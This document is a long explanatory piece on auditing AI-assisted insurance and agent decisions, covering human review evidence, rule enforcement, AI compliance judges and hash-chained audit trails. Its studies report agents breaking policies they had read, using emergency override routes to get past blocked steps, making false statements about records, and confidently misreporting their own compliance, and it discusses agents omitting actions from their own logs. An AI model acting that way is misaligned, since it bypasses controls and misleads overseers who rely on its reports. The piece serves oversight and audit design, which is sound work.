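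By analogy with SCHUFA, the claimant could argue that the assistant's draft was the real decision. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, while the insurer both ran the assistant and employed the handler. But the judgment makes the pattern across many cases relevant to a single one. If handlers had sent 9,990 of the last 10,000 draft refusals unchanged, the insurer would find it harder to argue that a person decided. It could reply that the drafts were good, but it would then need evidence of their quality.

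The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK, explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under either law, whether forty seconds of review is meaningful depends on what the handler knew and could do.

### Better evidence of review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one condition for meaningful control, that the system's behaviour should respond to the human's reasons. For the letter, the question is whether the handler would have stopped it if it had been wrong. No log entry from March shows this directly, but several kinds of evidence help.

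Claims software can easily record how long a draft was on screen. A very short time rules out careful reading in that window, but a long time proves little because the handler may have been away from the desk. Faster review is not always worse. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases were 6.0% more accurate and took over 25% less time per requirement with an AI assistant than without one. Decisions were also faster with Hossain and colleagues' last screen than with the full log, and if anything better.

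Time records can also change the work they measure. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on decisions about paying for care. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said that managers told her to work faster and threatened to fire her. Day had been catching errors in the files, including one where a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn. An insurer that uses review times as speed targets will get short reviews, but if an auditor demands long ones, reviewers may often leave files open without reading them.

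A log of opened documents is better evidence of whether a handler followed a rule about reading the medical notes, but it can still be wrong. Some software opens every attachment automatically, which creates entries for documents nobody looked at. A handler may also have read the notes on paper, or seen the relevant page in a preview that the software doesn't log.

Override rates show how often reviewers reject or change what the AI produced. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Whether that holds depends on the error rate and the number of drafts reviewed. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who has seen 50 has a 61% chance of having met no wrong ones, so a lack of overrides is little evidence either way. After 500 drafts that chance is below 1%, and zero overrides would suggest poor review.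 *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate isn't proof of good review either, and recommends combining such figures with a close look at individual cases. A reviewer could correct commas in a tenth of all letters and still miss every wrongful refusal.

Planted errors come closest to measuring whether the handler would have stopped a bad letter. The insurer inserts drafts that it knows to be wrong and counts how many the handlers catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If a handler approves one of these drafts, the insurer has to intercept it before it reaches a customer. The results can overstate how well handlers catch real errors if the planted ones are crude or if staff learn to recognise them. The results are also imprecise for individuals: a handler who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, but the true rate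 could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%.

A reason written at the time of the decision is valuable because it records the grounds before anyone complains. But the assistant can write the reason too, and handlers may paste the same sentence into every file. The insurer could ask for something that isn't in the draft, such as the page of the notes that supports the refusal, and an auditor could check for identical wording across letters. Even with both precautions, a handler could ask the assistant for the page number. Having handlers record their decision before the AI's draft appears avoids this problem, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking how often the decision and the draft disagree. If they never disagree over hundreds of difficult claims, handlers may be finding ways to see the draft first.

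### The case for approving batches

An organisation can divide its limited review time evenly or give more of it to the outputs where mistakes matter most. For example, a handler who reviews 100 letters for 40 seconds each takes about 67 minutes. If 90 of the letters agree to pay routine claims in full and ten refuse claims, the handler could instead approve the 90 as a batch in ten minutes and have more than five and a half minutes for each refusal, in the same total time.

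Anthropic's data give this idea some support. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work. They evidently pay more attention to plans, although many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger.

A batch approval is useful to an auditor only if its scope is fixed. In Zhao's example, a person approves a single permission listing several documents for one recipient before the agent sends them. The insurer's version should list the exact letters, set a maximum payment and expire at the end of the day. Anything outside those limits should go back to a person. Checking a random sample also helps, but it can miss many mistakes. If the handler reads 30 of 1,000 letters and finds no mistakes, up to about 10% of the batch could still be wrong at the 95% confidence level.

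Open-ended rules are riskier than approving each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 60% of these seven, while those who first set standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things blocked 40%.

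The rules themselves caused little of the harm. Participants who set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action individually. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because participants who chose "never" for a category didn't see its requests. Participants in every group felt about equally in control, so handlers' confidence in their own oversight would be poor evidence of it.

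Refusals are poorly suited to batch approval because they do more harm when wrong and the reasons differ from claim to claim. Rule 2 also requires the handler to read the notes before each refusal. An insurer should disclose any batch approval. If Cigna's doctors did approve denials in bulk, a letter admitting this would have given van Terheyden a much more accurate idea of how the decision was made.

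### The 40 seconds in March

Judged by its approval entry alone, the letter reaches level 4. A named handler accepted this text 40 seconds after it appeared. An adult reading at a normal speed of 240 words a minute would get through 160 words in that time, and would need about a minute and a half for a letter of 375 words. Much of a refusal letter is standard wording that an experienced handler can skip, so the handler may well have read the paragraph about the claimant's knee, but there was hardly time to read a set of medical notes as well.

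The handler might have read them earlier, though, and what the insurer can claim depends on the rest of its records:

- If the document log shows that the handler had the notes open for six minutes the day before, the insurer has good evidence for level 5. The 40 seconds would then be a final check by someone who already knew the case.
- If the log reliably covers every way of viewing the notes and shows that the handler never opened them, the approval stays at level 4. The handler could judge whether the letter read well, but not whether it described the claimant's knee correctly.
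- If nobody kept a document log, the insurer has evidence for level 4 and can't honestly claim anything higher.

Level 6 is out of the question in all three cases unless the handler saved a decision before the draft appeared.

The insurer could add evidence about the handler's other reviews. Suppose the same person approved 800 draft refusals that year, changed two of them, and caught three of ten planted errors. This wouldn't prove that the handler neglected this particular letter, but it would give the claimant reason to ask for a fresh review by someone else. If asked about the letter in November, the handler may remember discussing the notes with the claimant by phone in February. A recording of that call would be stronger evidence than the handler's memory or the 40 seconds.

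## Whether the organisation's policies were followed

Rule 2, which requires handlers to read the medical notes before any refusal, is a policy. If the claims software blocked every refusal until the handler had opened the notes, that would be a control. A log entry showing that this handler opened these notes the day before the letter would be evidence. An insurer can have any one of these without the others. For example, a conscientious handler may read the notes without being forced to, or somebody may have switched off the control that week. Sure uses the term policy drift for the common gap where an organisation documents a policy but never builds it into the prompts, tools and software that do the work.

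### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule, which determines what findings lead to what verdict.

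The claim "Our agent is safe" meets none of the definition's four requirements. Zhao adapted the definition from an international standard for assurance work, under which practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. The criteria are settled before anyone looks at the records so that an insurer can't pick whichever reading of Rule 1 the records happen to satisfy. It also matters who writes the records, because an auditor can trust a record only as far as they trust the people who could have changed it.

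Many claims about policy compliance have the form "every action of this kind complied with this policy". An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on such a claim. It is supported if the records cover every action in scope and each action complied. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

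The definition extends the earlier framework of Nian and colleagues, which judges one action at a time. They argue that a defensible verdict needs five things. For the insurer's letter, these would be:

- a usable record of the action itself, including what the letter said;
- its context, such as an earlier draft that somebody rejected;
- enough recorded detail to test the rule;
- the chain of people and software responsible;
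- protection against later changes to the records.

They also propose some measurements, including the share of an organisation's policies for which its records show whether the policy was followed. An insurer with 20 rules that could check 14 of them from its records would score 70%. Another is the delay between a violation and its discovery. If the insurer broke Rule 1 in March and found out only because the claimant wrote to it in November, the delay is eight months.

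### One email policy and four sets of records

Zhao gives the example of a law firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a policy, period or record. The auditable version is narrower. It states that all emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

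P-7 requires a grant for each such email. A grant is a permission that a separate system, the authorisation server, issues and records. It must state the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent. The auditor can therefore compare three records, each written by a different system: the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that all external email passes through.

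In State A the auditor has only the configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any address and that the firm set up an approval step. The auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration doesn't record emails.

In State B, three records agree about one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery four seconds later to the same recipient with the same attachment hash. This email therefore met P-7. Supporting the claim about March still requires matching records for every other email.

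State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account, but the server's log contains no grant for the email. If that log is complete, the email broke P-7 and contradicts the March claim. The confirmation shows only that somebody using that account clicked something in the agent's own software. A grant tied to the recipient and attachment shows what the person authorised, so the agent can't get approval for one document and then send another.

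In State D, the agent's log records no grant for an email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The remaining records don't show whether the email had a grant, so the verdict is undecidable and reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The insurer needs the same link between each approval and the text that was approved. Suppose a second approver accepts a draft that offers the claimant £2,000, and somebody then changes it into a refusal. The approval log would show two names, so a careless reader could conclude that Rule 1 had been followed. If each entry included the hash of the approved text, the auditor would see that the second approval was for a different letter.

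### Why one exception is enough

Suppose an insurer claims that two people approved every refusal above £10,000 in March. One refusal without two approvals would disprove the claim, but confirming it requires evidence about every such refusal. If there were 400 and the auditor finds two approvals for 399 of them, but the record for the last is lost, the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

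However, the auditor must know that the action cited as an exception really happened and was covered by the claim. If the violation is a missing step, such as a second approval, the log that should record that step must also be complete for the period. Completeness is hard to establish because a log with valid signatures can still omit an event.

Zhao's method leaves out sampling, which ordinary audits rely on. An insurer that can't show that every refusal complied could make a weaker claim, for example that at least 99% did. If an auditor drew 299 letters at random from a much larger number and found no exceptions, that would support this claim at the 95% confidence level. A regulator might well accept this, but it would be little use to the claimant, who needs to know whether their own letter is an exception.

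### Rules that records can settle and rules they cannot

Nian and colleagues call a policy structural if a machine can check it against recorded fields, for example "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Even a structural policy is undecidable if a field it depends on, such as the approver's identity for Rule 1, is missing from every relevant record.

Whether other rules were followed depends on what the text means. Zhao gives the example of a rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information". The auditor may have the complete text and still have to judge whether "the headteacher of the village school" identifies someone. Rules about a state of mind are even harder to check, because a record of what a person did is only indirect evidence of what they read, considered or believed.

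Rule 1 is structural, while Rule 2 is partly about a state of mind, so with records of the same quality the insurer can check compliance with Rule 1 more fully than with Rule 2.

| | Rule 1: second approver above £10,000 | Rule 2: handler reads the notes before refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Records and writers | Claim amount (claims database); approvals with names and text hashes (approval system); time of sending (mail system) | Document views (document store); time of approval (approval system) |
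| Supported if | Two different people with authority approved this text before it went out | Records alone can't show this; they can support the narrower claim that the handler opened the notes |
| Contradicted if | A complete approval log shows fewer than two | A complete log of every way to view the notes shows that the handler never did so |
| Undecidable if | The approval log has gaps and shows only one | The handler opened the notes, or the log has gaps |

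Records can therefore show that Rule 2 was broken, but they cannot fully establish that it was followed. An auditor who infers from a long viewing time that the handler read the notes should report this as a judgement.

The insurer could replace Rule 2 with a checkable rule, such as "the handler opens the notes and records the page that supports the refusal". Compliance would then be easy to prove, but a handler who searched for one damaging sentence and ignored the rest would comply. It may be better to keep Rule 2 as the requirement and use the checkable version to test whether handlers meet it, as long as nobody treats passing the test as proof that they did.

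### Turning a written rule into an executable check

Software can apply a structural rule before an action as well as after it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a system called FORGE that does this for AI agents. When an agent is about to act, FORGE holds the action, collects the recorded facts about it and the events that led to it, and tests them against rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for database queries. One of their example rules blocks a protected action that has no approval. Rule 1 could take a similar form:

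`Deny(a) :- SendsRefusal(a), ClaimAbove10000(a), not SecondApproval(a).`

This check blocks action *a* if *a* sends a refusal of a claim above £10,000 without a second approval. Most of the interpretation happens when somebody defines these terms. A programmer might read "claims above £10,000" as payments above £10,000, and the check would then never stop a refusal, because a refusal pays nothing. The programmer also has to decide whether a handler with two accounts counts as two approvers, and whether somebody without authority to refuse claims counts at all. The written rule leaves these points open, so the programmer has to settle them in the code, and a manager who can't read code won't see how.

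A language model can translate policies into rules that software can enforce, but this has its own risks. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or wrong rules, and that a simple rule language may be unable to express conditions about time or probability. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a correct policy limits who may receive an email and what it may contain, but the translation drops both limits. The agent could then break the policy even if the software enforced every translated rule.

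Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule, and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. These checks don't prove that the text and the rules mean the same thing, which would require them to agree in every situation the system could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous. Testing on examples is more practical. The insurer could enter a £12,000 refusal with one approval and see whether the software blocks it.

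FORGE guarantees that an action the formal policy denies will not run, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate. The second condition can fail for ordinary reasons. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, some with a second AI model checking each database change before it took effect. To save space, the software passed only the first 800 characters of each message to the checker. In one case the status of an order began at character 950, so the checker rejected a legitimate change five times and the system stopped trying.

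Without such checks, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations, and adding the checks did not reduce this rate by a statistically significant amount. Palumbo and colleagues had better results on the same benchmark with formal rules and stronger models. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The two studies measured different things, but an insurer should test its controls as carefully as the assistant itself.

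Checking steps one by one can also miss violations, because steps that each pass their own check can still break the policy in combination (*Compositional Policy Violations*, 2026). For example, if somebody entered the £12,000 claim as two claims of £6,000, neither would trigger Rule 1.

### Which version of the rule applied

Suppose the insurer raised the threshold in Rule 1 from £10,000 to £15,000 in June. An auditor who used the current rule in November would wrongly clear the March letter. The insurer therefore needs to keep the text of each version of the rule and the dates it was in force. If software enforced the rule, the insurer also needs the code from March, because it may not have matched the text.

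The assistant may have worked from yet another version. Sure describes a customer-support agent that retrieves a superseded policy and then behaves exactly as instructed. The retrieval log would show which copy the model received, and the policy archive would show which one it should have received.

The rule in force is sometimes spread across more than one document. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents 65 office tasks in which an AI agent has to follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, the handbook's author has changed the procedure by email, and according to the request, the email takes priority. An auditor with only an archive of handbooks would get the wrong rule for that day.

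### How reliably models follow policies

Rules 1 and 2 apply to the insurer's staff, but an agent that handled claims from start to finish would have to follow such rules itself. The evidence suggests that telling it to do so is not enough. Panavas and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, succeeded in 36.2% of attempts. A newer leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%, so progress is fast. Many failed attempts were also nearly correct. When the researchers allowed one failed requirement per attempt, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But they note that the failed requirement was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could do.

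Two of the failures involved rules like the insurer's. In a finance task, items above $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but the approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up five people's profiles to identify the approver, then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the item. In a pharmacy task, the handbook forbade submitting a case with a lab report more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a case whose report was one day too old. It did not open the report, whose file name contained the date, and then described its work as "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Nearly every failed attempt ended with a confident statement like this, so an auditor should give very little weight to an agent's own report of compliance.

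A record that the model received a rule is weak evidence that it complied. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked a required signature. Sometimes the user stated the rule in the request, and sometimes it appeared only in an internal document.

| Average share of tasks in which models broke the rule | User stated the rule | Rule only in a document |
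|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Instructions to keep going until finished | 8.5% | 43.6% |

When instructed to keep going, agents broke document rules at rates ranging from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. They rarely did so because they had missed the rule. In 98.3% of these violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, and in 87 of 98 violations that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Every task forced a choice between the goal and the rule, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. But the comparison suggests that the insurer should put an important rule in the agent's instructions as well as in the staff handbook.

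A model sometimes breaks a rule because its input lacks a fact needed to apply it. For example, an assistant can't apply Rule 1 if its input doesn't include the size of the claim. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies requests that look harmless without some missing fact about the organisation, and reports between 54 and 59 violations in 60 risky cases.

False information can mislead a model in a similar way. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer claims in a comment that the company has already approved a 20% credit, but the staff's record shows that it has not. Across 41 tasks with various traps, 19 current models committed at least one violation in 40% of the runs that produced an answer. The most common violation was a false statement about an action or a record.

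### AI models as judges of compliance

An insurer with thousands of letters may want to use a language model to check whether they follow its rules. Im tested this kind of check on the customer-service conversations, 120 of which two people had also labelled. In 11 of those 120, the agent had made a database change that the policy required it to refuse, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation.

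GPT-4.1 mini, which judged all 2,160 conversations, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but it passed 10 or 11 of the 11 forbidden changes, depending on the set-up. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy text. With the policy text it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered entirely correct. A simple program that compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one had happened caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55.

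The program had an unfair advantage because it was given advance information about which tasks called for a change, and there were only 11 cases. But an insurer often has this kind of information. It knows that a £12,000 refusal needs two approvals, so it should check Rule 1 with a database query and use the language model only for rules about meaning.

Compliance with those rules is hard to judge reliably. A model can't be expected to match human opinion closely where people disagree with one another, and Im's two labellers agreed on policy compliance for only 74% of the conversations, even after meeting to agree on criteria. That is not much more than chance would produce, given how often both answered "compliant". They settled the remaining cases by discussion. Labelling every conversation "compliant" would have matched their final labels an estimated 69% of the time, slightly more often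 than any of the four automated methods in the main comparison.

Long conversations make the task harder. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations in simulated contact-centre conversations, including 122 about insurance. GPT-5 flagged 83.9% of the insurance violations, but it judged every turn correctly, including which guideline applied, in only 30% of conversations. The researchers chose violations that another AI judge had missed, and newer models may do better.

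Rewording a policy can also change an AI judge's verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and three people certified the versions as equivalent. With the small models that companies often use as judges, the rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. They found no such effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. An insurer that relies on an AI judge should therefore keep the exact policy text, the prompt and the judge's version with each verdict.

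Giving the model smaller questions can help. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 guidelines from a company's playbook. The model answered factual questions, such as whether a contract set a deadline of ten days or less, and a program combined the answers using fixed rules. This gave the right result in 93.4% of cases, compared with 75.8% when the same model judged compliance directly. Accuracy overstates how well both methods work, because calling everything compliant would have scored 86.5%. On a score that measures only how well a method finds violations, the method with smaller questions scored 73.7 out of 100 and direct judgement scored 42.2.

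The advantage may shrink as models improve. On a smaller set of guidelines, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% from the raw policy text, close to the 87.1% that the two-part method achieved with an older Claude model. The two-part method also lets an auditor see which answer led to the verdict and check it against the contract.

### Conflicting rules

Suppose another rule requires the insurer to answer every claim within 30 days, and on the thirtieth day the only person who can give the second approval is ill. The handler must either miss the deadline or break Rule 1. The auditor should give a separate verdict on each rule, because breaking Rule 1 for a good reason is still a breach. If the insurer had decided beforehand which rule takes priority, the auditor can also check whether the handler followed that decision.

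FORGE has such an order built in, since a rule that blocks an action always overrides one that allows it. Here that would mean following Rule 1 and missing the deadline. This is a reasonable default for payments or emails that nobody can take back, but a late answer can also hurt a claimant, so managers should choose the order deliberately. Because the rules are formal, software can also check them for contradictions before anyone uses them, although it won't always find every contradiction.

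Tests of AI models provide limited evidence about cases involving more than one policy. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) points out that benchmarks of policy compliance usually base each question on a single policy. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) includes 150 conflicts between policies, but the correct answer to every one is to send the case to a person.

### Exceptions granted afterwards

In April a manager might notice the missing second approval and sign off the refusal. If the March version of Rule 1 required both approvals before sending, the letter still broke the rule, but the signature is evidence of how the insurer dealt with the breach, which a regulator may well count in the insurer's favour. If the March version allowed a manager to approve a letter up to 30 days late, the letter may have complied. The auditor has to establish both when the insurer introduced that exception and when the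 manager used it.

Auditors also need to check exceptions that were granted at the time. Many of the tasks by Lee and colleagues included an emergency route that skipped the normal procedure under stated conditions, but the situation never met those conditions. Agents most often broke the rules by taking this route after the normal one was blocked, which accounted for 52 of 178 sampled violations. One agent used a route meant for payments that a bank had returned, just after noting that this was the route's purpose. A log entry reading "emergency override accepted" shows only that the software allowed the action. To establish whether the policy allowed it, an auditor has to check the facts that were supposed to justify the emergency.

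### Vague rules

A rule such as "treat vulnerable customers with appropriate care" can be impossible to audit even when every record survives, because two competent auditors may read the same letter and disagree. The claim that the insurer followed this rule then fails Zhao's definition because nobody specified a decision rule, and collecting more logs won't help.

The insurer can make the rule more precise, for example by requiring a phone call before it refuses a claim from anyone over 80. Precise rules help both human and machine judges. When Malik and colleagues added a tightened version of each guideline to the original text, the model's accuracy in directly judging compliance rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. But a precise rule misses cases that the vague one covered, such as a 50-year-old claimant who has just been bereaved.

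Alternatively, the insurer can keep the vague rule and name a person, such as the head of claims, who decides what it requires in each case and writes down why. An auditor can then check that this person decided before the letter went out, and read the reasons. The record is evidence that the head of claims considered the letter appropriate, but it doesn't establish that the letter was appropriate.

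### A rule followed to a bad result

Suppose two authorised people read the notes and approved the letter, but both mistook a scan of the left knee for one of the right. The insurer followed both rules but still refused a valid claim. An auditor whose criteria are Rules 1 and 2 should report that the insurer complied, and can add that following them did not prevent the mistaken refusal. Treating the refusal as a breach would wrongly blame the two approvers and leave the rules unchanged.

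A policy violation is easier to overlook when the result is correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts "near misses", in which an agent completes a customer-service task correctly but skips a check that the policy requires before it changes the database. For a standard agent, near misses made up 25.4% of the changes in successful airline tasks and 47.6% in successful shop tasks. Guiding the agent through the whole workflow reduced these rates to 15.6% and 34.7%.

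Whether a near miss counts as a violation depends on the decision rule. Im's labellers agreed to call a conversation compliant if it ended in a state that the policy allowed, whatever had gone wrong earlier. By that standard, a correct refusal would pass even if the handler never opened the medical notes. But Rule 2 governs what the handler does before refusing, so the insurer would still have broken it.

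## Whether the records are complete and true

A missing second approval proves that the insurer broke Rule 1 only if the approval log is complete. Most verdicts in an audit depend on some assumption of this kind about the records, and three of them are easy to confuse:

- A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them.
- It is complete if it contains every relevant event.
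- It is true if its entries describe what actually happened.

A log can lack accuracy, completeness or integrity while keeping the other two. If a colleague approves the letter from the handler's unlocked computer, the log will name the handler as the approver. That entry is false, but it has integrity because nobody alters it afterwards. If the approval system crashes for ten minutes and fails to record an approval, the log is incomplete, though every entry in it may be true and unaltered. A clerk who later corrects a misspelt name makes the log more accurate but damages its integrity.

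Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether recorded events occurred and whether the accounts include every event. Zhao borrows this distinction and observes that suppliers often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, although tamper evidence shows only whether records have been altered.

### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

The usual way to protect integrity is a hash chain, which Nakrani's AuditWeave also uses. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

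hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the text of entry n, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses a fixed word such as "GENESIS" in its place. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character codes, but the invented ones below have four characters.

| n | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
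|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, assistant retrieves medical notes, version 3 | GENESIS | a3f1 |
| 2 | 09:14:20, assistant drafts refusal | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 09:15:00, handler approves draft | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose in October somebody changes "version 3" to "version 4" in the first entry, because version 4 of the notes fits the refusal better. An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 5d08 instead of a3f1, which exposes the edit. The forger could replace the stored hash with 5d08, but then the second hash no longer matches, and correcting that one breaks the third. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every hash in the chain, which changes the last one from e95b.

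This is easy for anyone who controls the log, so the protection depends on somebody else holding a copy of e95b, called a checkpoint. The insurer could have sent one to its auditor or to a public timestamping service in March. A checkpoint also guards against a simpler trick, deleting the last entry. Without entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain, and only an outsider who holds e95b would notice the deletion.

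Neither the chain nor the checkpoint can reveal an event that the software never recorded. Suppose the assistant's first draft, at 09:13, offered to pay the claim, and the handler discarded it and asked for another. If the software doesn't log discarded drafts, it writes the same three entries and calculates the same three hashes as it would have without the first draft. The claimant would want to know about that draft, but couldn't discover it even by checking the whole chain.

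### Audit trails that cover the model's history

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes using a hash chain to record more than single outputs. The trail starts when an organisation selects a model, or with the training data if the organisation trains its own, and continues through fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment and monitoring.

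Small programs called emitters report technical events from the tools that engineers already use. People record their decisions in the same chain, as approvals, waivers (limited permission to depart from a normal control) or attestations (statements, for example that a licence covers the data). They include each decision's owner, reasons and scope. Auditors can then filter these records by model or date and compare two versions of a system.

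Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose AI assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable. The audit trail would show which version of the assistant was running, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved its release. The bank would still have to interview staff and read other logs to find out why the customer got this advice, because the trail records the order of events without showing that one caused another.

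The most useful entry in the insurer's records might predate the claim. If somebody had changed the assistant's standing instructions so that it drafted a refusal whenever an exclusion might apply, the claimant would learn more from the record of that change than from the log of the refusal letter.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library, which shows that the idea fits into common software. They leave the question of how auditors and regulators would use such trails to future research. They also slightly overstate what the hash chain can prove when they write that replaying it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Detecting truncation requires a checkpoint or another outside record, as the three-entry example shows. They mention outside timestamping, but only as an option.

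### A valid log with a missing email

The law firm in Zhao's example claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March before it was sent. In State E, the last of Zhao's five situations, the agent's log records three such emails, and its hash chain and signatures all verify. But the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account.

There are at least three explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no matching approval, so the firm's claim is probably false if the agent sent the email. The auditor can't tell who sent it, because the gateway shows only the account. Zhao's verdict on this email is "undecidable" until another record, such as the identity of the program that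 connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

An auditor without the gateway's log would have seen three emails and a valid chain, with no reason to suspect a fourth.

### Why no rule can make up for a missing record

Zhao proves that this problem can't be solved by examining the agent's log more cleverly. The proof uses a simplified model of an audit with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that didn't happen.
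- Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- An approval that an independent writer records under somebody's account really came from that person.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind for the period.

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

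Two different histories of March could produce the same log. In the first, the agent sends emails A and B, both with valid approvals. In the second, it also sends email C without approval and leaves C out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same two entries either way, so any rule must give the same verdict for both histories. A sound rule has to return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first.

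Whenever a violation could have happened without leaving a trace in the independent records, no sound rule can support the claim, however many entries the audited party supplies. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of those entries don't help, because they protect only what is in the log, and email C is not in it. Likewise, if only the agent's own software recorded that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it.

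These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An auditor can catch email C with an independent record of all email, but the agent might also be able to share files through a web link that bypasses the gateway. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that no such route exists.

Some of the assumptions are also more favourable than real conditions, in which people share passwords and software can record things that never happened. Relaxing these assumptions adds possible histories, which makes firm verdicts even rarer. But the proof is about rules that never err, and ordinary audits don't require that. An auditor who knows that a log has matched outside records for years may reasonably consider a hidden violation unlikely. The proof doesn't rule out that judgement, but it does mean the auditor should present it as a judgement about probability.

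### Independent of whom?

All three logs in Zhao's example belong to the same law firm. The gateway is independent of the agent and the team that runs it, which is enough for the firm's managers to check on the agent. That independence would not satisfy an outsider who distrusts the firm, because the firm's IT department could edit the gateway's log too.

The insurer's claimant is that kind of outsider. For the March letter, the records might divide like this:

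| Event | Insurer's own record | Record outside the insurer's control |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital supplied the notes | Document store | The hospital's copy of what it sent |
| The notes reached the model | Retrieval log | The provider's copy of the request, if it kept one |
| The handler opened the notes | Document-viewer log | Usually none |
| The handler approved the letter | Approval log | Usually none |
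| The insurer sent the letter | Claims system | The letter itself, and the records of any outside mailing company |

The outside records cover what entered or left the insurer. They are weakest on the approval and on Rule 2, which concern what happened on one employee's screen. Timestamping each approval with an outside service would prove that the entry existed in March and wasn't invented in November, but not that the right person made it.

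Outside records are more useful for checking completeness. If an outside company posted 401 refusals of large claims in March and the claims system lists 400, the insurer needs to account for the extra letter. Auditors should check each list against the other, because a letter missing from the insurer's list suggests a gap in its log, and one missing from the mailing company's list may never have been sent. Zhao recommends naming a second writer to record every type of action with serious consequences, and comparing the two records routinely, before there is a dispute.

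### Sixteen agent frameworks without an outside record

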